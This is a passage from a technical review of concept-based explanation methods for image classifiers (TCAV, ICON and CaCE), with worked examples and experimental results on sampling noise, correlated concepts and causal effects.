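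The other setting, α* = 1/(τ√(s − 1)), imitates the average over s separate CAVs. For s = 5, the curve is half as steep, and the second photograph contributes 0.69. The analyst has to estimate τ for each input because it varies between inputs.

### Should a fixed sample be split?

An analyst with N examples can train one CAV on all of them or divide them into s batches and train a CAV on each. Schnoor and colleagues argue for the single CAV. In their model, the batch CAVs scatter around the full-sample CAV with a known covariance, s − 1 times that of the full-sample CAV. The analyst can then use the α* curve to calculate the exact probability that a batch CAV gives a particular photograph a positive sensitivity. Splitting the sample only estimates this probability from s draws, so the result has the same mean but more noise.

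For a neutral concept, the α* curve has 33% less variance than splitting when there are two batches, and the reduction approaches 36% as the number of batches grows. An earlier version of the paper used a logistic curve and reported a reduction of roughly half.

The paper's formulas also show how much the choice matters for one input. The table assumes 400 examples and gives the mean score, with its standard deviation in brackets, for a neutral input and for one with μ = 0.1σ:

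| Procedure | Neutral input | Input with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV, count of signs | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.98 (0.15) |
| Five CAVs from 80 examples each, average of the counts | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.81 (0.17) |
| One CAV, curve with α* for s = 5 | 0.50 (0.18) | 0.81 (0.12) |
| One CAV, curve with α† | 0.50 (0.29) | 0.92 (0.13) |

Splitting the examples makes the score for the neutral input vary much less, which supports Wenkmann and Garreau's advice. For the other input, it slightly increases the variation and lowers the mean from 0.98 to 0.81, because a CAV from 80 examples gets the sign wrong more often. So the two papers disagree less than their recommendations suggest, since Wenkmann and Garreau look for the best way to use a count of signs, while Schnoor and colleagues replace the count. Someone whose software counts signs still has good reason to average several runs, but should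 report the number of examples per run, because the expected score depends on it.

The argument relies on the normal distribution. The result for whole classes is exact if the activations are Gaussian, the CAV is a difference of averages and the analyst knows the true covariance. Averages over many examples tend towards a normal distribution, so the model is reasonable for large samples. With 40 examples and thousands of units, both the approximation and the estimate of τ are more doubtful.

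Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and three training runs of the network. They used samples of 40, 160 and 400 examples and drew 250 CAVs in each setting. To compare the method with averaging, they split the sample into five batches. Class scores varied most with ordinary TCAV and least with α*. For every method, the variance fell as the sample size N grew, though generally more slowly than 1/N.

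The ranking of the concepts hardly changed. The rank correlation was close to 1 both between α* and the average over batches and between α† and ordinary TCAV. An analyst who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts scores highest would gain little from the new formula. It is more useful when a concept scores near 0.5, where counting signs can make sampling noise look like an effect.

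### Differences that remain with unlimited data

Sampling noise is only one reason for conflicting scores. Nicolson and colleagues study three properties of CAVs that can change a score even with plenty of examples: CAVs from different layers are not equivalent, a CAV can contain other concepts, and it can depend on position.

To test these properties, the researchers built Elements, a synthetic dataset of pictures containing several small objects. Each object has a colour, brightness, size, shape, texture, texture shift and position, and the researchers decide which combinations may occur and which define a class. If a class consists of striped triangles, a network that recognises it without error must be detecting stripes and triangles, unless the dataset contains a shortcut. Generating an image takes 0.004 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for CLEVR, a dataset of rendered 3D scenes, so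 researchers can produce many versions with different correlations.

**Layers.** Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding the first at an earlier layer has the same effect as adding the second at a later one, for every input. Writing f for the computation between the layers, the condition is

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂.

Networks rarely satisfy the condition that adding v₁ to the input of f changes its output by the same v₂ for every input. Suppose f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Adding 1 to a = 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to a = −3 changes nothing, so no single v₂ fits both inputs. The researchers prove that the condition can hold only if f is a linear function plus one that repeats exactly every v₁, which is very unlikely in a trained network. In an image classifier, even a v₂ that they optimised to meet the condition left an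 error. Ordinary CAVs for stripes did worse than the optimised vector but better than random ones, so the layers probably represent related aspects of the concept.

To measure how often this affects conclusions, they compute the share p of layers where a concept scores above the average for random CAVs and define consistency as |2(p − 0.5)|. Consistency is 1 if all layers show the same direction of effect and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Even splits were uncommon, at 5.5% of cases on Elements and 2.1% for the photograph network. But consistency was 0.5 or lower in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively, which means at least a quarter of the layers showed the opposite effect from the rest.

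A CAV is entangled if it also separates examples of another concept. The researchers check for this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. When colours and shapes were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. The similarity was only slightly higher in the version that gave red its misleading TCAV score, where triangles were the only red shapes. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for one concept.

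CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative similarities. Moving along the CAV for red then also moves away from blue and green, so the effect on the output may come from any of the three colors.

In a convolutional network, an analyst can split a CAV into one vector for each image position and calculate each vector's length. The resulting map of spatial norms shows which positions can contribute to the TCAV score. When the concept photographs had stripes only at the edges, the long vectors were also near the edges.

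Besides testing several layers, Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking that similarities between CAVs match the known relations between concepts, and plotting the spatial norms. These checks take little effort and can reveal a bad CAV, but they don't always give a usable answer. In their melanoma network, the concept "ruler" (images where a ruler lies beside the skin) scored above the random level at one layer and below it at another. The CAVs were almost equally accurate at both layers, so there was no reason to prefer either result.

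### Stable scores for the wrong direction

Many of the scores for clinical concepts in the melanoma network agreed across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as doctors would expect. But the similarity check raised doubts. When the negative set consisted of images that lacked a feature, the CAV for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones and zero or negative similarity with every other concept, so its closest match was its opposite. The researchers suspect that the shared negative images caused this. Since the CAVs trained with random negative images had poor accuracy, they conclude that neither negative set gives meaningful TCAV scores.

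The bird experiment shows that a larger sample can make this kind of error more visible. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV from pooled photographs may partly encode the species. Schnoor and colleagues therefore built a second reference direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the differences. The error of some smoothed scores, measured against this reference, rose modestly as the sample grew, because the CAV came closer to the pooled direction.

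No choice of α corrects that. A value of 0.95 from the α† curve means that, under the model, the output very probably rises with a small step along the direction the CAV is estimating. Repeating the run cannot show whether the network would name a different species if the same bird had differently coloured wings, because that is a causal question.

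## ICON: scoring correlated concepts together

As with the red triangles, TCAV can give a concept a high score merely because it is correlated with another concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports TCAV scores for the concept "dog" across the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Most scores were close to 0.5, as expected for unrelated classes, but the scores for primates were much higher, which suggests that the CAV also represents something dogs and primates have in common.

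A simpler way to address this problem than arranging the concepts in a tree is to use a method that scores them all together and divides the credit among them. ICON (Independent Canonical coNcept decomposition), the method of Rane and colleagues, does this. Because it uses no hierarchy, it helps to show whether flat tests make errors because they lack a tree or because they ignore correlations.

### How ICON divides up a layer

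An ICON score is the share of the variance in a layer's activations that a concept explains. The analyst needs an auditing dataset with labels for every concept and for the outcome, which is the true answer the network is supposed to predict. Before scoring, the analyst rescales every concept and every unit to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The first step is partial least squares, a statistical technique for relating two large sets of correlated variables. Write H for the table of activations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and C for the table of concepts, with the outcome as an extra column. The technique looks for a list of unit weights u and a list of concept weights v, both of length 1, that maximise

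Cov(Hu, Cv).

Here Hu is a weighted sum of units and Cv is a blend of concepts, for example mostly "stethoscope" with some "lab coat". In TCAV's terms, u is the CAV of the blend. The algorithm then subtracts from H what Hu explains and from C what Cv explains, and searches the remainders for the next pair, so the layer's components are uncorrelated with one another. It stops when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

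The second step divides the credit for each blend among its concepts. ICON ranks them by their squared weights in v and enters them in that order into a regression that predicts Hu. Each concept gets the extra variance that it explains on entry, so the first one keeps everything that it shares with the others. Statisticians call this a sequential, or Type I, sum of squares. The importance of concept k is the total over all components i,

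Imp(k) = Σᵢ gᵢ Δᵢₖ / Var(H),

where Δᵢₖ is the extra variance that the concept explains in component i, and gᵢ converts variance in the component into variance in the whole layer. These shares and the unexplained share add up to 1.

### An example with two concepts

Take the earlier photographs in which 80 of 100 people with a stethoscope wear a lab coat, against 20 of 100 without one. The correlation between coat and stethoscope is 0.6. Suppose that a layer has only one unit, so that there is only one component, and leave out the outcome to keep the sums short. With s and c for the standardised concepts, consider two invented networks:

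- Network A: activation = 0.8s + noise
- Network B: activation = 0.5s + 0.4c + noise

Network A does not use the coat, but its activation still has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with the coat. Its correlation with the stethoscope is higher, at 0.8, so the stethoscope enters first and explains 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance. The coat then adds nothing, and 0.36 remains unexplained.

In network B the correlations are 0.74 for the stethoscope and 0.70 for the coat. The stethoscope again enters first and gets 0.74², or 0.55. The two concepts together explain 0.65, which leaves 0.10 for the coat.

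The table compares ICON with three older measures. Marginal R² is the variance that a concept explains alone, partial R² is the explained variance lost when the analyst removes the concept from the full list, and Shapley R² is the explained variance that the concept adds when it enters the list, averaged over all orders of entry.

| Measure | Stethoscope, A | Coat, A | Stethoscope, B | Coat, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
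| Marginal R² | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Partial R² | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Shapley R² | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| ICON | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

For network A, ICON gives the right answer, while marginal R² gives the coat a false importance of 0.23. If the stethoscope were not on the list, ICON would also give the coat 0.23, but the unexplained share would rise from 0.36 to 0.77. That rise would show that something is missing, but not what it is.

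For network B, the two concepts have similar weights, but ICON gives one concept more than five times the other's share. If both weights were 0.45, one concept would get 0.52 and the other 0.13, and sampling noise would determine which got the larger share.

Statisticians have long objected to this kind of rule. In *Variable importance in regression models* (2015), Grömping calls sequential shares "unacceptable" because they depend on the order in which variables enter the model, unless the variables have a natural order, which is rare. In *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007), she warns that letting the data choose the order can produce quite arbitrary shares.

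Rane and colleagues, who cite the 2015 review, reply that there is no unique way to divide the variance that correlated concepts share, so every method needs a convention. They chose theirs for screening, where the aim is a short list of candidate concepts with few false alarms. The weights in v also show which concepts could account for the same variance. The defence is reasonable as long as nobody takes a small share as proof that a concept is unimportant.

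A share of zero can also mislead anyone who wants to know about causes. Grömping points out that a variable may add nothing to a regression because it acts entirely through the other variables. Suppose a network that reads lung scans responds only to scarring. If "smoking" and "scarring" are both on the list, smoking may get a share near zero, even though it causes scars and therefore affects the score.

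### A simulation with known answers

To compare ICON with other methods, Rane and colleagues used ToyBrains, a simulator that draws small pictures of shapes from sixteen attributes such as position, colour and intensity. They linked these attributes to 100 concepts and an outcome. Only 15 of the concepts affect the picture, and two of those also affect the outcome, which makes them confounders. Of the other 85, 60 are only correlated with one of the 15, three affect only the outcome, and 22 are unrelated to anything.

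The correct score of a concept z is the share of a layer's variance that comes from setting z to its different values:

Var(E[H | do(z)]) / Var(H),

where do(z) means an intervention on z and E is the average over everything else in the picture. For the 85 concepts that do not affect the picture, this is exactly zero.

The researchers trained 90 networks, covering six strengths of confounding, five architectures and three random starts. Each method received 30 of the concepts and 500 test images. The seven baselines were the three R² measures from the example, standardised regression coefficients, linear probes and two versions of TCAV. The researchers rescaled every method's scores to add up to 1 and measured error as the total variation distance from the correct scores, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. An error of 0.22 means 22% of the importance is on the wrong concepts.

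| Layer | ICON | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier inner layer | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| Later inner layer | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output score | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

Part of the gap between ICON and the probes and TCAV arises because probe and TCAV scores are not shares of variance. They would differ from the correct scores even if they ranked the concepts perfectly, so the comparison with the four regression measures is fairer.

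The errors on irrelevant concepts are more informative than the totals. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance wrongly given to irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12 for linear probes and 8 to 16 for marginal R², but only 1.0 to 1.2 for ICON. Partial R² and the regression coefficients didn't get worse with correlation either, though even at zero correlation they gave irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON did.

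So methods that adjust for the other concepts remove the false importance that grows with correlation, and none of these methods uses a tree. ICON's further advantage over partial R² seems to be mainly that it needs less data. At the later inner layer, ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images, and partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it. This matters in medicine, where researchers often have concept labels for only a few hundred patients. ICON was also more accurate with long concept lists. At the same layer, its error stayed near 0.20 as the list grew from 5 to 100 concepts, while the baselines' errors ended between 0.40 and 0.85.

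The simulation could not show any benefit from a tree, because none of its concepts is a more general version of another. It also ignores combinations of concepts. In the earlier example, the output is high if exactly one of A and B is present. When A and B are independent and each is present half the time, the output has no correlation with either, so ICON would give both a score of zero. By the formula above, these scores would count as correct, since setting either concept alone does not change the average output.

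### Variance in a layer and effects on the output

A concept can explain much of a layer's variance without affecting the output. In ToyBrains, for example, thirteen concepts affect the picture but have nothing to do with the outcome. Depending on the strength of confounding, they accounted for 72 to 84% of the correct importance at the earlier inner layer, 32 to 46% at the later one and only 1 to 2% at the output. Even perfect ICON scores for the earlier layer would therefore assign most of the importance to concepts that hardly influence the network's decision.

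Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept through several layers. If its share of the variance shrinks away before the output, the network has merely encoded the concept. If the share lasts to the output, the concept probably drives the prediction. ICON's scores can be compared across layers because they are always fractions of the variance, whatever the size of the layer.

The opposite error is also possible, since a network can rely heavily on a feature that explains very little variance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that answers two unrelated yes-or-no questions about each input. One answer depends on a simple linear feature and the other on a complicated nonlinear one. The network answers both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the answers, the linear feature explains over 50% of the variance and the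 nonlinear one about 5%. The final step computes only two weighted sums of that layer, so most of the layer's variation cannot affect the answers.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports the original experiments. It measures a feature's strength by regressing the activations on it, much as marginal R² does. Part of the gap came from the order of learning, and it narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. A concept's share can therefore depend on training history as well as on what the network does with the concept. Lampinen and colleagues still consider such analyses useful because the strongly represented feature did affect their network's behaviour, but there is a danger of dismissing the weakly represented one.

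At the output, a concept's share of variance is much closer to a measure of how much the network relies on it, because the variance is in the score itself. But ICON has no advantage there over partial R², an ordinary regression measure. ICON is clearly better at the inner layers, where variance is a worse guide to what the network uses.

### Artefacts in skin-cancer images

Rane and colleagues next tested ICON on networks that classify photographs of skin conditions. They removed all images with a visible microscope lens and inserted an artificial lens into a chosen percentage of the melanoma images, from 0 to 90%. They trained one network on each of the ten resulting training sets. The more often the lens appeared in training, the more it improved a network's accuracy, from 0.2 percentage points at 10% to 7.0 at 90%. ICON's share for the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43%.

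The next test used only the network trained on images without the lens. The researchers varied the correlation between lens and melanoma in the auditing dataset from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON always gave the lens less than 1%. The share the linear probe gave the lens rose with the correlation and reached 12%. A similar test added a timestamp that was absent from every network's training images and made it correlate with the lens. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%, while ordinary TCAV gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the auditing dataset.

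These results clearly show that correlations in the auditing dataset mislead probes and TCAV more than ICON. The correct score may not be exactly zero, though, because a network can respond to a mark it has never seen, for instance if a black ring hides part of the lesion. Comparing the network's outputs for the same photograph with and without the lens would settle this.

Both tests with rising correlations also concern artefacts that should score zero, so they measure false alarms, not missed shortcuts. When the researchers audited networks that had learned to use the lens, the correlation between the lens and melanoma was only 0.30. Because ICON lets the outcome compete with the concepts, at a correlation of 0.94 it could attribute most of the variance shared by the lens and the outcome to the outcome. The experiment does not show how often ICON would then miss a real shortcut.

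The percentages above are shares of the variance that the listed concepts and diagnoses explain together. In the networks with 0% and 40% lenses, they left at least about 80% of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer, and about 55% and 42%, respectively, at the output. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the unexplained variance includes both missing concepts and listed ones that the network encodes nonlinearly, and that ICON cannot separate the two. They suggest a nonlinear form of partial least squares as future work.

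### Two brain-scan studies

The last two applications used scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, with 30 concepts ranging from blood pressure to scanner settings. Nobody knew the correct scores, so the researchers had to check the results in other ways.

One network estimated people's age from their brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's predictions to true age and less than 1% to all other concepts combined, leaving 22% unexplained. A linear probe gave high ranks to employment status, sex and several other concepts that correlate with age.

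The researchers took the top five concepts from each method, eight distinct concepts in all, and ran two checks. For six of the concepts, they could compare a test group in which the concept no longer correlated with age to a group of the same ages in which it still did. If the network used the concept as a stand-in for age, its errors should be larger in the first group. None of the differences was significant, and the largest average difference was 0.069 years. This fits ICON's result that all these concepts matter little, but the researchers could not run this check on either method's top concept (employment status for the probe, scan date for ICON).

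The second check was a conditional test of whether the prediction still depended on a concept given age and the other seven concepts. It predicts both the network's output and the concept from those eight variables, then tests whether the residuals are correlated. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* applies the same kind of test to clusters of units and controls the family-wise error rate (FWER). Scan date, reaction time and frequency of drinking passed the second check, and they were also ICON's top three concepts after age. The agreement is encouraging, although both methods adjust for other variables in the same group of people. It also depends partly on the strict threshold, since blood pressure missed the limit of 0.00625 with a p-value of 0.0065.

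The other network classified people as binge drinkers or people who never binge, with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the network's output to sex and almost none of the rest to the outcome. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it ranked body mass index, other health-related concepts and the outcome highly too, so it was unclear whether the network had detected any real sign of drinking. The correlation between sex and binge drinking in the data was 0.23. If the sexes and the two drinking groups are about equal in size, guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time, which is enough to account for the network's accuracy.

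Rane and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on a sample where sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of the original success depended on that correlation. The remaining 3.3 points above chance could come from a weak sign of drinking or from another shortcut. Because retraining produces a different network, this check doesn't show how the first network would respond if only the sex-related features of a scan changed.

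## CaCE: the causal effect of a concept on a prediction

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect (CaCE) as the average change in a trained network's prediction, over many images, when only one concept in each image changes. To measure this, an analyst has to change the concept in each image and run the same network again.

### Setting a concept

Write f(I) for the network's score on an image I, and C for a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0). Then

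CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where E is the average over images. The expression do(C = 1) means that someone sets the concept to 1, whatever value it would otherwise have had. Without the "do", E[f(I) | C = 1] is the average over images that happen to contain the concept, along with everything that tends to accompany it.

Goyal and colleagues describe an image as the product of two steps. The first draws the values of all the concepts together, so cars and bicycles can be correlated. The second, g, turns these values into pixels and adds random details. An intervention overrides the value of C between the two steps and leaves the other concepts at the values already drawn. The measured effect depends on g, so pasting the same cut-out of a car into every street scene could give a different effect from photographing streets with real cars in them.

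For a concept with several values, such as colour, the analyst compares two of them, a and b:

E[f(I) | do(C = a)] − E[f(I) | do(C = b)].

Goyal and colleagues get one number per concept by taking b to be the image's actual colour and averaging over the other colours. (Their formula divides by the number of all values, including b, which looks like a mistake. Taken literally, it gives a concept with no effect a score slightly different from zero.) *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which studies explanations by language models, also averages over all the alternative values of a concept.

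The effect can also be defined for a single input. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, do this for restaurant reviews. If x is a review that came out of a particular dinner u, and c′ is a new value for a concept such as food quality, the individual causal concept effect is

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x).

The first term is still an average because the same dinner with worse food could have led to many different reviews. With a single edited review x′, the estimate is f(x′) − f(x).

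### A difference of 0.8 and an effect of 0

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for circles and 0 for squares, and ignores the background. There are 100 images of each shape. Ninety of the circles and ten of the squares are on blue, and the rest are on green.

| | Average output on blue | Average output on green | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images as collected | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| All 200 images repainted in one colour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

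In the first row, blue images get high scores because most of them show circles. In the second row, each background appears behind all 200 shapes, half of them circles, so the average score is 0.5 for both backgrounds and the causal effect of the background is 0.

Goyal and colleagues tried this with a real network that classified bars as horizontal or vertical. Ninety per cent of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. Changing only a bar's colour didn't change the network's prediction, so the CaCE of colour was 0, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. They also report that TCAV gave colour no importance when both colours were equally common in each class. But Schrouff and colleagues found significant TCAV scores for colour in a similar experiment with randomly coloured bars.

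### Where the counterfactual images come from

Goyal and colleagues deal with confounding by producing counterfactual images. They doubt that the common statistical method of comparing cases that match on every confounder would work for photographs, because nobody can list everything that links a concept to the rest of a scene.

The reliable way to measure CaCE is to control how the images are made. If a program draws the bars, it can redraw each bar in the other colour with the same position and width. The average difference in the network's output between the two versions is the exact CaCE for that way of making images, and Goyal and colleagues use it as ground truth.

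For other images they train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress and rebuild images. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, z, and the decoder turns z back into an image. In the version they use, both parts also receive the concept label and the class label. This allows two estimates:

- **Dec-CaCE** uses only the decoder. It draws a random z, generates one image with the concept and one without, and compares the classifier's scores for the two. The class label stays the same.
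- **EncDec-CaCE** starts from a real image. The encoder finds its z, the decoder generates a version with the concept label flipped, and the classifier scores the original and the generated version. This also gives an effect for each single image.

Both need only the classifier's outputs, whereas TCAV also needs its activations and gradients. A more recent method, *OCCAM* (2026), has the same advantage. It proposes concepts for each photograph, removes them one at a time and records how the class scores change.

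### Results on four datasets

The paper compares the estimates with TCAV and with ConExp, a simple baseline that uses the CaCE formula without the "do". In the circle example, ConExp would be 0.8.

**Bars.** This test uses the bars described above, with different shares of red in each class. When 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical ones were red, the true effect of colour was 0, but ConExp gave 0.21 and TCAV gave 0.76. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the network did use colour, and the true effect was 0.58.

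In the coloured-digits experiment, each handwritten digit has a typical colour, and the researchers varied how closely the images matched it. They obtained the ground truth by recolouring the digits. Here the effect is the average absolute change in the probabilities of the ten digits, so it can't be negative. Its maximum is 0.2, when all the probability moves from one digit to another.

The researchers pasted an object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. They got the ground truth for its effect by adding or leaving out the object. They chose these two classes because they are easy to confuse. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the classifiers learned to ignore the object, so its true effect was zero.

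A classifier labelled celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset as male or female, and the concept was blonde hair. No ground truth exists for real portraits, so as a substitute, StarGAN, a separate image generator, changed the hair colour.

The next table gives the mean absolute error of each method, averaged over the levels of bias reported for each dataset.

| Dataset | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
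|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Coloured digits | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Objects in rooms | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Faces (compared with StarGAN) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.60 |

The TCAV column overstates TCAV's failure because a neutral TCAV score is 0.5, while a neutral CaCE is 0. ConExp is the fairer comparison because it has the same units as CaCE. It overestimated the effect at every level of bias in all four datasets, as expected from confounding.

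Dec-CaCE did well throughout, but EncDec-CaCE did not. For the strongly biased bars, EncDec-CaCE gave 0.30 where the true effect was 0.58, and in another setting it gave 0.04 instead of 0.39. For objects in rooms, its average error was larger than that of ConExp. This may be because z still contains traces of the original colour or object, so flipping the label changes the image too little. Random values of z would reduce this problem.

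EncDec-CaCE's very small error on faces is weak evidence in its favour. The StarGAN reference comes from the same procedure, which compares a real portrait with an edited one, so any error the procedure introduces could affect both numbers.

Since there is usually no ground truth, Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on the generator. The class label should have a large effect, and a random label unrelated to the image should have almost none. For coloured digits the effects were 0.152 and 0.003, so the generator passed both. But they warn that passing doesn't show that an estimate is correct. A generator that adds make-up whenever it turns hair blonde could pass both checks.

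Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) also found this disagreement with TCAV in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, using a classifier that labels people in portraits as attractive or not. For young women it had labelled unattractive, the TCAV score for arched eyebrows was 0.995, but giving them arched eyebrows changed the label in only 3.4% of cases. For young men, the figures were 0.977 and 0.3%. A tiny but consistent push towards "attractive" could explain these figures, but not why removing arched eyebrows from men who had them changed the label to "attractive" in 21.4% of cases, when the TCAV score for removal was 0.011. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts influenced the TCAV scores.

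### Edits that change too much

The accuracy of a CaCE estimate from generated images depends on the quality of the edits. In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) mention generators that may fail to add a moustache to an image of a woman, or may start removing features associated with women. If other features are removed, the change in a classifier's output would be partly due to their removal.

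Newer generators produce much more realistic images but still have this problem. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) study diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Users often turn up a setting called guidance to make an edit more visible. This strengthens every attribute in the request, including those that should stay as they are, so asking for a smile can also make a person look older and add glasses.

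To measure such side effects, Xia and colleagues tested how much more easily separate classifiers could recognise each attribute in the edited images. When three existing methods changed the patient's sex in chest X-rays, the score for attributes that should have stayed the same rose by 5.7 to 10.7 points. With separate guidance for the attributes that should change and those that should not, the rise was 0.6 points. This approach requires someone to specify in advance which attributes belong in which group.

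Goyal and colleagues train their autoencoder on the classifier's own training images. Bjøru and colleagues warn that if two concepts are correlated in such shared data and only one has a label, the generator may learn to change both under that label. The classifier may have learned the same combination, in which case the analyst would credit the whole effect to the labelled concept.

Coarse labels cause a subtler error. CelebA labels everyone as either young or not young. Bjøru and colleagues note that if a person is nearly old and the generator receives the label "young", the edited portrait may look younger than the original, even when only the glasses were meant to change. If the classifier's age prediction was already near the decision boundary, the younger look can flip it, and the flip is then wrongly attributed to the glasses.

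One safeguard is to have people label what the generated images show. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) does this for synthetic faces and compares the algorithm's output with the human labels instead of the generator's settings. Annotators would notice unwanted glasses, but probably not a faint change in texture that a network can detect.

### Opposite effects that cancel

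Even with perfect edits, CaCE can be zero for a concept that the network always uses. For example, if a lab coat raises the doctor score in clinics and lowers it by the same amount in kitchens, the two effects can cancel in the average.

Abraham and colleagues define an absolute causal concept effect, but it would also be 0 for the lab coat, because it averages over all inputs for each pair of concept values before taking the absolute value. It is designed to keep the change from good food to bad from cancelling the change from bad to good. To detect the lab coat's effect, the analyst would have to take the absolute value of each ICaCE before averaging, or look at clinics and kitchens separately.

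Separate results for each group are useful even when no effects cancel out. Bjøru and colleagues found that grey hair was enough to change a classifier's prediction from young to old for 31.8% of the people it applied to, but the figure was 58.0% for men and 18.1% for women.

### Total and direct effects

Age affects hair colour, so there are two ways to define the effect of age on a prediction. The total effect covers everything that follows from making a person older, including grey hair. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) describes the direct effect as the response to a change in one variable while all other factors stay fixed.

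Suppose a network's score for "old" is 0.3A + 0.4G, where A is 1 for an aged face and G is 1 for grey hair. Suppose also that ageing a person raises the probability of grey hair from 0.1 to 0.6. The direct effect of age is 0.3, and the indirect effect through grey hair is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the total effect is 0.5. If the weight on grey hair were −0.6 instead, the indirect effect would be −0.3 and the total would be 0, even though both concepts affect the score.

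Goyal and colleagues' definition keeps the other concepts at their original values, so CaCE is a direct effect with respect to those concepts and depends on which concepts are listed. If grey hair is listed, for example, ageing a face must not change the hair colour. Otherwise, any greying that comes with ageing the face counts towards the effect of age.

With a complete list of physical features, the direct effect of age would be zero, because age would be visible only through those features. Bjøru and colleagues regard this as a reason to prefer total effects, which stay the same however long the list is. They use a causal graph that lets hair colour and glasses change when age does. The classifier still classified one young woman as "young" when only her age was changed, but as "old" if she also had grey hair or glasses. The estimated probability that changing her age would change the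 prediction was therefore 0 with independent concepts and 0.121 with the causal graph. For young women without make-up, the probability that adding it would change "unattractive" to "attractive" was 0.353 with independent concepts and 0.410 with a graph in which make-up also affects how the nose and eyebrows look.

To estimate the total effect, though, the analyst needs to know how the concepts influence one another in the world. Bjøru and colleagues relied partly on a language model to choose the directions of the arrows, and they concede that the link from gender to smiling is arguably not a true causal process. If a network uses only hair colour, age still has a total effect on the output because it affects hair colour. This is relevant to someone asking what the network would output for an older person, but an engineer who wants to know which concepts the network uses needs the direct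 effects.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, avoid image editing by measuring effects inside a model. They take an existing network and train new layers on top of it that represent each concept by its own vector and compute the output from these vectors alone. They then divide the total effect of the input on the output as

TE = DE + IE₁ + … + IE_J + IE_μ,

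where IEⱼ is the part that passes through concept j and IE_μ is what remains because the concepts interact. The direct effect DE is zero because the input can't reach the output except through the concept vectors. Training also penalises the model if an absent concept affects the output or if the separate contributions fail to add up. This gives well-defined effects without a generator, but they are effects of changing the vectors in the new layers. They don't show how the output would respond if the concept changed in the input, which is what CaCE measures.

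### Setting a general concept

A taxonomy raises a further difficulty that the CaCE papers discussed here do not address. The discussion below is therefore inferred from the definition of CaCE and from research on causality in other fields.

Nobody can put "animal" into a photograph without choosing an animal. Suppose a network gives an empty field a score of 0.3 for "farm", and that adding a cow changes this by +0.6, a dog by +0.1 and a shark by −0.2. If πₛ is the share of species s among the animals that the analyst adds,

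CaCE(animal) = Σₛ πₛ × (effect of adding species s).

For the same network, the effect of "animal" is +0.42 with 70% cows, 20% dogs and 10% sharks, but −0.06 with 10% cows, 20% dogs and 70% sharks.

Total cholesterol is a well-known case of this kind from medicine. It is mainly the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) points out that two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on heart disease, so studies reach contradictory conclusions about total cholesterol. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) argues that the effect of such an aggregate has a precise meaning only once someone specifies how the components change when the aggregate does. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) likewise requires modellers to state how they intervene on a high-level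 variable.

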